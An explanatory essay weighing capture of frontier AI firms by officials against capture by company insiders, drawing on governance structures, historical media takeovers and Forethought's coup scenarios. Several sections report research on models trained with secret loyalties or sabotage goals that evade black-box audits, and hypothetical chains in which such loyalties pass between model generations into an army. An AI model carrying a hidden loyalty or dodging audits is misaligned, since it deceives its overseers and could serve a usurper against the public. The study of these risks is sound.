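# Capture of frontier AI firms by government officials and by company insiders: which risk is greater, and do government checks reduce it?

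## What are the two kinds of capture, and who fears which?

A frontier AI firm, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, develops the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. A few executives run each firm, and these systems already write software and search computer networks for security holes. If the systems keep improving, the people who decide what they do, and for whom, will hold a good deal of power. Governments have begun to ask for a say. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) cites a July 2026 Financial Times report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was floating a plan for every leading AI company to give US sovereign funds a 5% stake. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half. Giving the government a say might stop a firm's leaders from misusing its systems, but it might also let officials misuse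 them.

Two groups are best placed to take control of a frontier AI firm. Insiders are the firm's founders, executives and controlling shareholders. Incumbents are the people who hold executive office in a government at a given time, and their appointees. The distinction between incumbents and "the state" matters because a legislature may grant the state a right that lasts for decades, while the winners of the latest election exercise it.

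Capture means using a firm, or a check on it, for the private or partisan ends of a few people, against its lawful purpose. Economists usually use the word more narrowly, for a regulator that comes to serve the industry it regulates. A standard case is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once set airline routes and prices in the United States. President Carter brought in the economist Alfred Kahn to fix it, but Kahn decided that only abolishing it would help passengers. The wider sense covers abuse by government officials and by company insiders.

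Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe an extreme example of each kind in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study from Forethought, a research group that works on the transition to advanced AI. In the insider example, a chief executive replaces his staff with AI systems that obey him and orders them to build a secret loyalty into the next generation, so that it serves him while appearing to serve whoever operates it. Each generation passes the loyalty on to the next, and eventually an army buys systems that have it. In the government example, a head of state cites national security to put all frontier AI development under a new agency, and keeps for himself an AI workforce with superhuman skill in persuasion and legal analysis. His party wins landslides, he takes selected opponents to court, and eventually he dissolves the legislature. Both examples are hypothetical and assume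 AI systems far more capable than those of 2025.

Both also end in illegitimate power, meaning power that someone gains or keeps by breaking or disabling the rules that let others contest it. Most capture would fall well short of that. For example, an official might pressure a firm to make its chatbot more favorable to his party, or a founder might use the firm's systems to smear a business rival. Voters, courts and competitors could still act against either of them.

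### Five rights a government can hold

A government check is a right over a firm's decisions that law or a binding agreement gives to a public body. The good or harm it can do depends mostly on which of five rights it is.

| Right | What the holder may do | Can it stop the firm? | Can it steer the firm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be informed | See test results, safety plans and records of use | No | No, though knowledge adds weight to other pressure |
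| To veto | Block a decision | Yes | Only where blocking one course forces another |
| To appoint or remove | Choose or dismiss directors or executives | Yes, through those people | Yes, through those people |
| To direct | Order a decision | Yes | Yes |
| To own | Take a share of profits and cast the votes that go with the shares | Depends on the votes | Depends on the votes |

A veto is hard to classify because its effect depends largely on what the firm was about to do. In principle it only stops things, which is why Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want contracts that let firms and governments each veto especially dangerous projects or deployments. But vetoing a plant closure amounts to ordering the firm to keep the plant running. When Japan's Nippon Steel joined with U.S. Steel in 2025, the US government took a golden share, which carries veto powers out of proportion to its value. The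 R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that the Trump administration has since used that share to keep the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

A veto over an AI firm's release of a new model can only delay the release, but a veto over withdrawing a model, ending a military contract or tightening a safety rule could force the firm to continue something its own staff thought unwise. The holder can also trade consent for a favour on another matter. So a veto works as a brake only if the law confines it to new and risky steps, and even then the holder has some room to bargain.

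Whoever has the right to appoint or remove a firm's leaders can steer it without giving orders, because the people they appoint make its decisions. Nvidia's case suggests that officials can sometimes get the same result without that right. Nvidia makes the chips on which most AI development depends, though it is not usually counted as a frontier AI firm. On 11 November 2026 its board accepted the resignation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, amid reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted him. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*, the chairman said on 17 November that the directors did not intend to bring him back, and on 22 November they voted unanimously to do so.

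In between, President Trump argued for Huang's return at a press conference and sent members of his administration to work on the directors. "The board decided to do what we wanted to do," he said in a later interview, quoted in The Business Times' *Trump rewrites the lame-duck rules with flex on Nvidia CEO* (2026). Nvidia said in a statement that its board "received input from senior levels of the United States government" and concluded that Huang posed no security risk (Mollman, *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*, 2026). Directors may have wanted him back anyway, and the share price rose by about 30% on the news. Still, the government held no stake in Nvidia and had no evident legal power over the appointment, so a list of formal rights gives only a minimum estimate of official influence. A government already has leverage over a firm that it regulates,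 buys from and can investigate, even without further legal powers.

Owning shares in a company brings both a financial interest and voting power. The federal government has taken stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term, according to a Cato Institute count reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The largest is roughly 10% of the chipmaker Intel. A stake of that size carries few votes and cannot by itself stop or steer a company, but it does change the owner's motives. Tad DeHaven, an analyst at Cato, told CBS that the government is supposed to be a neutral referee and now has a stake in some of the teams. Doug Farrar, a former Federal Trade Commission official, sees an opportunity in this. Cato Institute's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* quotes him calling stakes in the AI supply chain possible "leverage for a future president of either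 party". A stake with a majority of the votes also brings the right to choose the board and, through it, to direct the firm.

### The institutional possibility frontier

Economists described this trade-off in general terms before frontier AI firms existed. *The New Comparative Economics* (Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues, 2003) starts from two dangers that every society faces. "Disorder" is the loss that private people inflict on one another, for example through theft, fraud, monopoly pricing or bribing judges. "Dictatorship" is the loss that the state and its agents inflict, for example through confiscation or rules that shield a favoured company from rivals. In this sense, every democracy has some dictatorship. Capture by company insiders is a form of disorder, and capture by incumbent officials is a form of dictatorship.

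A state with more power to control private abuse also has more power to commit abuses of its own. If *d* is the loss from state abuse, *f*(*d*) is the lowest level of private abuse that the country can achieve at that level of state abuse. Plotted with *d* on the horizontal axis, the curve *f* is the institutional possibility frontier. It slopes downward, and Djankov and his co-authors assume that it flattens out because the first increments of state power prevent more private abuse than later ones. The best institution minimises the total, *d* + *f*(*d*), which happens where the slope of the curve is −1 and one more unit of state abuse reduces private abuse by exactly one unit.

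Four ways of controlling business lie along the curve, in order of rising state power: market discipline, private lawsuits, regulation and state ownership. When shares are sold to the public, for example, sellers may tell the truth to protect their reputation, or because cheated buyers can sue. An agency may require sellers to disclose certain facts and punish those who don't. Or the state may take over issuing shares entirely.

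How far a country should go toward state control depends on how well it can restrain its own officials. Suppose, with invented numbers, that moving an industry from regulation to state ownership would cut losses from private abuse by 10. The move would be worth making in a country with a free press and an open, competent government, where it might add 4 in losses from state abuse, but not in a country without them, where it might add 15. The choice also depends on the industry. Djankov and colleagues think that armies and police forces are usually public because private control of them would do too much harm, and they find the case for regulation strongest where the private parties are badly unequal in strength. If forecasts of very powerful AI are right, frontier AI firms fit both descriptions.

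Their account of American railroads and big industry after the Civil War probably offers the closest precedent. Large companies could hire better lawyers than injured workers and smaller competitors could, and some bribed judges and legislators. New technology had shifted the whole curve outward, making every available choice worse, and had steepened it, so extra regulation prevented more harm than before. On this reading, the reforms of the following decades were an improvement, but state abuse also grew because a more powerful state was more valuable to capture.

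AI may push the curve outward in the same way, but its effect on the slope is much less clear. Stronger insiders are a reason for more state control. But Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect cheap AI labour to let officials use legal powers they now lack the staff to use, including surveillance and the selective prosecution of opponents. Each step toward state control would then add more to the risk of capture by officials. Some interventions increase both risks instead of trading one for the other. In the 2003 paper, price controls can increase both political favouritism and bribery, and a badly drafted check on AI firms could likewise make both kinds of capture more likely.

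The framework's largest gap for this question is that it compares levels of loss without accounting for how long a capture lasts or whether anyone can reverse it. In the paper's example of Peru, Alberto Fujimori ended a guerrilla war and restored growth while his intelligence chief bribed much of the elite, and the authors judge the bargain "probably efficient". They also note that the democratic process drove Fujimori out when he tried to consolidate his dictatorship. If he had been able to stay permanently, the same calculation would look quite different.

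Suppose a capture does harm *c* each year and has a probability *r* of ending in any given year. Its expected length is 1/*r* years, and its expected total harm is *c*/*r*. A capture that does 10 units of harm a year and has a one-in-four chance of ending each year does an expected 40 units in total. One that does only 5 units a year but has a one-in-a-hundred chance of ending does 500. As *r* approaches zero, the total grows without limit, and the comparison between insiders and incumbents depends almost entirely on which of them would be harder to dislodge. But nobody has measured *r* for a world with very capable AI. Davidson and his co-authors fear that it could be close to zero for either group, because a ruler who can replace soldiers, officials and even his own allies with loyal AI systems no longer needs anyone's cooperation.

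Permanent capture also undermines the idea of choosing a point on the curve. Djankov and his co-authors say the position of a country's curve depends on its civic capital, roughly the capacity of its people to cooperate. A country that has overregulated can normally deregulate, but if a captor has closed the courts and the press, nobody can make that correction.

### Public control, private control, or each against the other

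In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders propose turning the two firms into national laboratories under congressional oversight, with their computing centres run like water or power utilities. The founders of OpenAI, and then of Anthropic, feared what unrestrained corporations would do with AI and set up laboratories that were supposed to behave better. On Schneier and Sanders' account, each then gave way to the same market incentives. Their best argument is that if people who set out to resist the profit motive couldn't do it, finding better founders is unlikely to solve the problem, and the ownership has to change.

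Schneier and Sanders would nationalise the firms only if the firms failed in the financial markets. Their proposal is aimed at greed, and they hardly consider a founder or president who wants to seize power. They rely on "democratic control", meaning control by Congress, but federal agencies ordinarily sit in the executive branch, where the president picks most of the leaders. For violent insider capture, the better argument for public control is probably the one made about armies, that some capabilities are too dangerous to leave in private hands at all.

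The R Street Institute rejects both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright ownership, and the "soft" kind, meaning equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships. Much of its case concerns innovation and cronyism, but its argument about speech bears on capture. That argument is strong because it assumes only ordinary politicians with grudges, not a would-be dictator. Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, has threatened broadcasters' licences in the name of the public interest over their coverage of the Iran war and a late-night host's jokes about Trump. Officials with similar power over AI firms could press them to change the answers their chatbots give millions of people, and few users would notice.

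R Street's safeguard is competition among many firms and models, along with broad taxes and general regulation. That works only while there are many firms. Davidson and his co-authors expect fewer, because training costs keep rising and the first firm to automate its own research could pull far ahead. R Street proposes little that would protect against the leaders of such a firm.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear capture by both officials and company insiders, so they want each group to check the other. In their view, governments should oversee the firms, firms should write limits on government use into their contracts, and legislators from all major parties should know what the most powerful systems can do. They oppose merging the firms into one national project unless other dangers require it, because a single project would have no rival able to audit its systems for secret loyalties,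 and every public body would depend on one supplier. They admit that a determined leader could strip away many of these protections. But they argue that many people who might seize power are opportunists who would take an easy opening but would not work for years to create one, so even removable obstacles may prevent a large share of attempts. This argument seems to me the most persuasive part of the Forethought study.

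The sharpest objection to this scheme came from a reader's comment on the forum post that announced the study. In a cynical world, the commenter wrote, leaders would "mitigate" the risk of a coup by installing their own allies to supervise or run the AI firms, so that anyone who seized power would be on their side. The commenter raised this idea without endorsing it. Another reader replied that such a strategy can succeed for only one small group, that allies often turn on each other, and that nearly everyone would do better to join forces against any coup. The first reader agreed but doubted that leaders would see it that way, since both superpowers supported dictators of doubtful loyalty during the Cold War.

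The objection is strongest against the rights to appoint and to direct, because those let an incumbent put an ally in charge. It is weaker against a right to information that opposition legislators share, or against a narrow veto, which an ally could misuse but could not use to control the firm's systems. Huang's return to Nvidia shows a president helping to decide who runs a company at the centre of the industry, with an assurance about national security as part of the argument. It doesn't prove the commenter right, because there is no evidence that Trump wanted control of anyone's AI systems. An incumbent who honestly fears a rogue founder would ask the legislature for the same right of appointment as one who wants the founder's power, and both would cite national security.

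## How could insiders capture a frontier AI firm?

In Forethought's insider example, a chief executive ends up with an army that is secretly loyal to him. He needs control of the firm that nobody else can overrule, AI systems to replace staff who might object, sole use of the strongest models, and a buyer in the government or the military. Control of the firm comes from share classes and company charters, not from better AI, and some founders already have it.

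### Who can overrule the chief executive?

A company's directors normally appoint and can dismiss its chief executive, so control depends largely on who chooses the directors. In November 2026, five leading American developers differed a good deal in who chose their directors.

| Firm | Who chooses most of the directors? | Who could remove the chief executive against his will? |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (including xAI) | Elon Musk | Nobody |
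| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Nobody, in practice |
| Google | Its two founders | The founders, through the board |
| Anthropic | An independent trust | The board |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation | The board |

Among insiders at frontier AI firms, Elon Musk has the firmest control. His rocket company, SpaceX, has absorbed xAI, which makes the Grok models. When SpaceX listed on the stock market in June 2026, he was chief executive, chief technology officer and chairman, and held more than 82% of the votes, according to Digital Journal's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026). Wang and Binnie's *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* (2026) reports that only holders of class B shares, which have ten votes each, can remove him from those posts. Musk owns about 94% of those shares, according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on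 the company*. Lucian Bebchuk, who studies corporate governance at Harvard Law School, told Wang and Binnie that the provision is uncommon. Boards can usually dismiss a chief executive, even where a founder could then replace the board.

Shareholders can hardly sue Musk either. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, where a company may block lawsuits by shareholders who together own less than 3% of its stock. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) values SpaceX at about $1.77 trillion at the offer price, so a 3% stake would have cost about $53 billion. SpaceX also requires arbitration, which prevents investors from joining in a class action. Musk told Tesla investors in 2025 that he wanted enough control there to steer the company, but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy", a limit that SpaceX does not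 place on him.

Facebook, now Meta, and Google both created shares with extra votes before they listed. At Facebook, the votes became concentrated in Zuckerberg's hands as other early investors sold. For years Meta resisted activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, then in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the matter, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Zuckerberg seems to have given way because of legal liability, since shareholder votes could not force him to. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, could replace its hired chief executive, Sundar Pichai, but no outsider could replace the founders.

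Anthropic divides control between its founders and the outside trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, elect four of the seven directors. Seven co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other questions, including the election of the other three directors. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on 19 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), but the people who bought the shares can't outvote the trustees or the co-founders.

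Any four of those seven founders decide how to use the share (Protos, *Anthropic IPO Live*), so Dario Amodei, the chief executive, cannot use it alone. If they can't reach a majority, its votes follow the split among public shareholders. The share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' holding company for 90 days (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026). Power at Anthropic therefore depends much less on one person than it does at SpaceX, though very few people still hold it.

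The trustees have no direct power to dismiss Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. The board chooses the chief executive, according to Anthropic's description of the trust. To remove him, the trustees would have to persuade their four directors to act, or replace them with people who would.

It is less certain whether the trust would survive such a fight. Fortune (2026) reported that, before the listing, a supermajority of investors could terminate it. The blogger thezvi says in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the listing documents, that the founders can now overrule the trust if employees vote with them. Employees get special votes on a few matters, roughly in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

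thezvi also considers the trustees a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Four of the five seats have occupants: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a physicist, and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. They could probably recognise financial misconduct. Noticing that someone had tampered with a model would take a different kind of expertise. Anthropic has also used an exemption from Nasdaq's usual independence rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that nominates directors, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

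The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints OpenAI's directors. In October 2025, under conditions agreed with state attorneys general, OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork For IPO* (2026) describes it as still "technically under the control of a nonprofit". The June 2026 paperwork was a step toward a stock market listing. One critic told Fortune that if the structure depressed the share price, he wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

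### The OpenAI board and Sam Altman, November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit directors have tried to overrule their chief executive once. On paper, they had final authority over the profit-making company, they chose their own successors, and no shareholder could vote them out or sue them. In November 2023 they dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them.

Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, quickly hired Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman to rebuild OpenAI inside Microsoft, and most of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow. Altman was chief executive again a week after his dismissal. The directors who had voted against him, including chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, eventually left the company. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) describes how Altman then consolidated his power and OpenAI came to look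 like an ordinary technology company.

The directors lost because they had legal control of the company but not of what made it valuable. The researchers could take their knowledge elsewhere, and Microsoft could offer them computers and salaries. Staff also had their own stakes in the company to consider. If the directors had held out, they might have been left in charge of a company with little value.

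Altman's firing and return tested a private check, but nobody has shown that he was trying to seize power. Staff who believed that their chief executive was planning a coup might well have sided with the board, so the episode is weaker evidence about violent capture than people sometimes claim. It is good evidence about more ordinary capture, where the chief executive is popular, the complaint against him is vague and everyone's shares are at stake. McDonnell and Rozenshtein worry that unusual company structures will give regulators false comfort, and Altman's return supports that worry.

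AI could change the result of a similar dispute. If models did most of the work, a staff walkout would do the firm much less harm, so directors could dismiss the chief executive and keep the firm running. That would help them only if the models followed their instructions. A chief executive who personally controlled the accounts and passwords for the models could lock out the board after being dismissed, and a court order might take weeks to enforce.

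### How the people who could refuse disappear

In one of Forethought's examples, a firm builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some of the engineers want ethical limits as well, but managers object that these would hurt productivity, and the managers win the argument. Nobody in the example is plotting anything, but the firm now has an AI system that will do unethical things so long as they are legal, and these could include planting a secret loyalty in the next model.

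This step has only partly happened. Anthropic still had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. But the leading firms want to automate their own research for commercial reasons. thezvi describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI systems improve the next AI systems, and says the company claims it will otherwise lose to its rivals. Altman has named an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's three big goals. Even a founder with no bad intentions would therefore remove many of the employees who could resist a capture, and a later, worse chief executive would inherit the company without them.

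Exclusive access can develop if one firm pulls ahead of all the others, or if a few people inside a firm get systems that their colleagues can't use.

Forethought's researchers expect fewer leading firms. They compare frontier AI to a natural monopoly because training a model is very expensive and serving one more customer is cheap, and they cite an estimate that the largest training run will cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027. A firm with a large enough lead could extend it by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging them.

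Costs have risen, but no monopoly has appeared, and a lead that lasts only a few months gives nobody much exclusive access. Anthropic alone has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal. Yet it lost ground to OpenAI and others in the third quarter of 2026, and thezvi thinks its newest model has since put it back in front.

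A mild form of exclusive access is already normal inside the firms. When the Forethought study appeared, firms were using new models internally for months before releasing them to the public, and employees could use versions with few safety guardrails. Hundreds or thousands of people had this access, which made it hard to abuse. The study predicts that this group will shrink for legitimate reasons, as firms restrict models that are good at hacking or weapons design to fewer employees. A chief executive can then claim an exemption by saying that the restrictions slow him down, and can also direct more of the firm's computers to his own projects. Once models do the research, few employees will need access to the strongest ones.

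The danger of an insider's head start depends mostly on how fast models improve. If they improve slowly, a lead of a few months gives little advantage because others soon catch up. If automated research made them improve many times faster, the same lead could give one person far more capable models than anyone else has. Much of the case for violent capture by insiders rests on this acceleration, which is a forecast.

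### Secret loyalties and the auditors

In 2025 Forethought's researchers believed it would be very hard to plant a secret loyalty in a prominent model unnoticed. Doing so took so much technical work that many people would have to know, and any deception models were capable of was easy to discover. The researchers expected both obstacles to weaken once a chief executive could have AI systems do the work.

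Researchers have since planted such loyalties in small models. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, they trained openly available models of three sizes to behave as normal assistants except in narrow circumstances, where the models encouraged users to take extreme and harmful actions that favoured one politician. They then ran several black-box audits, which examine a model's answers but not its internals, and varied how much the auditor knew in advance. Auditors who didn't know whom the loyalty served could hardly tell these models from ordinary ones. Detection improved when they knew the beneficiary but remained low overall. Monitoring the training data did reveal the loyalty.

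The result is worrying because insiders control the training data. An outside auditor who is only allowed to question the finished model has the weakest of these methods, and a chief executive with something to hide would have good reason to allow nothing more. The auditors promised in the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 will probably need access to the training data as well as the model to find a hidden loyalty.

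These loyalties were narrow, however, which limits their use to someone planning a coup. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* sorts secret loyalties by how often they are active and how much discretion the model has. At one end, a specific trigger sets off one planned action. At the other, the model constantly assesses its situation and chooses how to help whoever it is loyal to. Taking over an army would need something closer to the second. A model that acts on its loyalty in many situations gives auditors more behaviour to notice, though it may also be capable enough to detect that it is being audited.

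Anthropic has tested its own audit on larger models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company and mixed them with two harmless ones. A human working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs without accusing either harmless model. But nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, and five models is a small sample. A company's own audit is a reasonable defence against a model that has gone wrong, but a weak one against a chief executive, since the auditors ultimately work for him.

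For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret geopolitical loyalties. To make the behaviour harder to detect, they trained the models not to confess when asked directly. They then gave an automated auditor different sets of tools to find out which work best. This kind of benchmark lets auditors practise on cases where somebody knows the answer, whereas in a real case only the culprit would know whether there was anything to find.

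It is still conjecture that a model could pass a loyalty on to its successor, though firms, including Anthropic, do use models to help develop the next generation. Each new generation gives auditors another chance to find the loyalty, so even a poor audit is worth repeating. As an invented example, if each generation is audited once, each audit has a one-in-five chance of finding the loyalty, and the audits are independent, then the loyalty has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of getting through five generations undetected before an army buys the resulting model. With ten generations, the chance falls to about 11%.

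The audits might not be independent, however. An auditor who repeats the same method will probably keep missing the same things, in which case the loyalty's chance of escaping detection stays close to 80% no matter how many generations there are. That chance could be higher if a compromised model helps with the audit. Forethought's list of unknowns includes whether interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, can detect secret loyalties, and whether developers can remove one they find.

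*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions the nearest real case, a frontier model already on the market that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This was far from a coup and may not have been planned, but it required no autonomous weapons or automated laboratory. An insider who only wants millions of people to hear his opinions already has most of what he needs.

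### Getting into the army

A company executive has no place in the chain of command, so he can't openly order military AI systems to obey him, as a president could by citing his position as commander-in-chief. He has to make the systems secretly loyal to him and keep that loyalty hidden while the military tests them.

Forethought's researchers think that this could still work if one firm were far ahead of the others. That firm might become the main supplier of military AI and also the only organisation competent to check it. They also suggest that an insider with exclusive access could hack autonomous weapons that the army already uses, or secretly design and build his own. He might not need many, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out.

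All of this is conjecture. The first two routes need armies that have already handed much of their fighting to fully autonomous machines. When the researchers wrote, military AI only followed instructions, and human operators were responsible for keeping within the law. Armies can also close off much of this path by buying from several suppliers and keeping soldiers in charge of the weapons. The third route needs factories, materials and secrecy on a scale that would be hard to achieve even with excellent software. An insider who fails to get his systems into the army might still use superhuman political advice or propaganda to gain power, but voters, courts and soldiers could then refuse him.

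### Which restraints weaken as AI replaces staff?

Founders of today's AI firms already face competitors, employees, investors and the law, and any one of these would probably stop such a plan long before it reached an army. But some of these restraints depend on human staff, so AI will weaken some more than others.

Employees are the restraint that weakens most directly as software takes over a firm's work. Staff can dissent by leaving to build a rival, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI in 2020, and they can report what they notice. Both restraints depend on people who understand the work and whom the firm would miss, and a firm run mostly by software would have few of them. Staff may also use their power to protect a chief executive, as OpenAI's did in 2023, so losing them doesn't always favour him. But a board can still appeal to staff, which it can't do with software that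 obeys only the chief executive.

Competition is a check on insiders that doesn't depend on any one firm's staff. Customers can switch, and a rival with an equally good model can look for flaws in other firms' models. But this check fails if one firm pulls far ahead, and competition also gives every firm a strong reason to automate quickly. A founder who kept a large human staff as a safeguard might fall behind.

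Investors have mostly given up their votes. Amazon and Google each own Anthropic stakes worth more than $100 billion, but their shares generally carry no votes. Their leverage comes from supplying computing. Anthropic plans to spend about $111 billion on Google's cloud computing and $110 billion on Amazon's, so its models run largely on other companies' machines. As software replaces staff, cloud providers gain some of the power that OpenAI's researchers had in 2023 because the firm couldn't work without them. This may be the only private restraint on insiders that grows stronger. But it wouldn't restrain insiders at Google, which owns its data centres, and a cloud provider would have to discover the insiders' plan before it could cut them off.

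Ordinary law still applies whether people or AI systems do a company's work, but private lawsuits have already proved a weak check. Musk sued to remove Altman from OpenAI's leadership and undo the company's conversion, and in 2026 a judge dismissed the case after a jury found that he had filed too late. SpaceX's rules now keep nearly all of its shareholders out of court. Prosecutors don't need to own shares and aren't bound by arbitration clauses, but they do need evidence, which in company cases often comes from colleagues who saw something and kept the emails. AI systems could log every instruction, which would be better evidence than a colleague's memory, but the founder's own firm would keep the logs.

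## How could officials capture a frontier AI firm?

Unlike founders, officials already have soldiers, prosecutors and tax inspectors. But few of them understand the firm's models, and they usually have no legal right to tell its staff what to do.

An official might want a firm for its AI systems, which could help him stay in power, though that is still a forecast. Or he might want the company itself, which can give jobs, contracts and money to his allies and make life harder for his critics. Governments have long used broadcasters, newspapers and oil companies this way, and it doesn't require advanced AI.

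### AI that openly obeys a head of state

Security forces limit what any government can do, even a dictatorship. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence as AI takes over their work, argues that soldiers and police can refuse particular orders. They may also turn on a government that mistreats them or the people they come from, or stand aside while others overthrow it. Automated surveillance and autonomous weapons would weaken both restraints, and a state that could predict protests might break them up before they put pressure on it.

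Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry that a head of state could openly ask for military AI that obeys him and present this as ordinary discipline. Tax authorities, prosecutors and intelligence agencies could then adopt similar systems, citing cost or speed, until AI that took instructions from his office did most of their work. Each replacement of staff with AI might be legal by itself and might even save money.

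Suppose, for illustration, that an illegal order needs 500 people to cooperate, and that each independently has a 1% chance of refusing. The chance that all 500 obey is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, which is less than 1%. If AI systems that never refuse do the work of all but ten of them, the chance rises to about 90%. Real refusals aren't independent, because soldiers watch what their comrades do, and one refusal rarely stops an order. Still, it is hard to dispute that replacing people with such systems makes an illegal order more likely to be carried out. Copies of a single model also tend to respond to an order in the same way, so either nearly all of them refuse or nearly none do.

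A model's refusals therefore matter a great deal, and at present its developer largely decides what they are. An official who wants obedient systems has to persuade or force the developer to remove the refusals, or find a developer who never put them in. Forethought's researchers want AI systems to follow the law rather than any one person. That would help, but in the short run "lawful" tends to mean whatever the government's lawyers consider lawful, and a court may take months to correct them.

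Officials could also try to control who uses the strongest models. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and gave chosen defenders early access through a programme called Glasswing. *mythos and ai enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such a model reduces the number of people needed for targeted disruption, and that Glasswing leaves a few private actors to choose who gets it. The post is about private power, but if only a few people decide on access, an official seeking control would also have only a few people to pressure.

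### How a small stake becomes control

Officials rarely need a majority of the shares to control a company. Typically they start with a stake or a board seat, which gives them some votes and a reason to take part in decisions. They then make it clear that refusal will bring penalties, such as a tax case, a new rule, a lost contract or a demand to repay a loan. The board replaces managers who resist, or those managers leave. After that, officials seldom need to order anything, because the new managers know they got the job because their predecessors resisted. Golden shares, such as the one in U.S. Steel and those that state bodies hold in some Chinese internet firms, formalize part of this leverage.

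A government with a minority stake can win shareholder votes with little support from others because many shareholders don't vote. Suppose a government holds a fraction *s* of the votes and the other shareholders cast a fraction *t* of theirs. The government wins if it gets more than ½ − *s*/(2*t*(1 − *s*)) of the votes the others cast. If *t* is 60%, a government with 10% of the votes needs about 41% of the others' votes, so it still has to persuade many of them. With 27.5% it needs only about 18%.

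Buying an ordinary stake in several leading AI firms, such as SpaceX and Anthropic, would not let a government pick the directors, because of founder control. But the share structures that make a founder hard to remove also concentrate control in a few people, and a government can threaten a few people much more easily than thousands of shareholders.

### Three news companies

The Russian television network NTV had an owner of this kind. Vladimir Gusinsky founded it in 1993, and it became known for independent reporting on the war in Chechnya and for *Puppets*, a satirical show that mocked Vladimir Putin. Its parent company, Media-Most, owed money to the gas company Gazprom. On 11 May 2000, four days after Putin's inauguration as president, armed tax police raided Media-Most's offices.

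The authorities arrested Gusinsky in June and freed him three days later, once he had agreed to sell Media-Most, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *European Court of Human Rights condemns Russia in media case*. An agreement accompanying the sale guaranteed his freedom in return, and Russia's press minister was among those who agreed to it. Gusinsky then fled to Spain and refused to sell, and prosecutors announced a new investigation.

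In January 2001 a Moscow court gave Gazprom's media arm control of a disputed 19% of NTV, giving it a majority. Gazprom called a shareholders' meeting on 3 April and replaced the director-general. The journalists held out for eleven days, and thousands of people demonstrated in their support. On 14 April, eleven months after the first raid, staff arrived to find armed guards who admitted only those willing to sign a letter supporting the new management. Half of the 50 editorial staff resigned. By July Gazprom had essentially taken over the rest of Media-Most, though the state owned only 49% of Gazprom at the time, as the Jamestown Foundation noted.

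Because the debt was real, Gazprom could call all this a business dispute. But the Kremlin had also sent NTV a list of demands, including that the show *Puppets* drop its Putin puppet. Under threat, the show did so for a time while Gusinsky still owned the network.

Turkey's government took over the Koza Ipek group without buying a share. The group owned gold mines, two newspapers and two television channels, and its owner was close to the movement of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric who had fallen out with President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Prosecutors accused the group of financing the movement. In late October 2015, less than a week before a general election, an Ankara court put trustees in charge of the group's companies, and two days later police forced their way into the studios. The newspapers soon reappeared with coverage friendly to the government. About four months later the trustees closed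 both newspapers and both channels, citing losses. The government blames Gülen's movement for the attempted coup of July 2016, so it may have sincerely feared the movement. Still, the court could have protected the group's money without letting trustees change the newspapers' politics days before an election.

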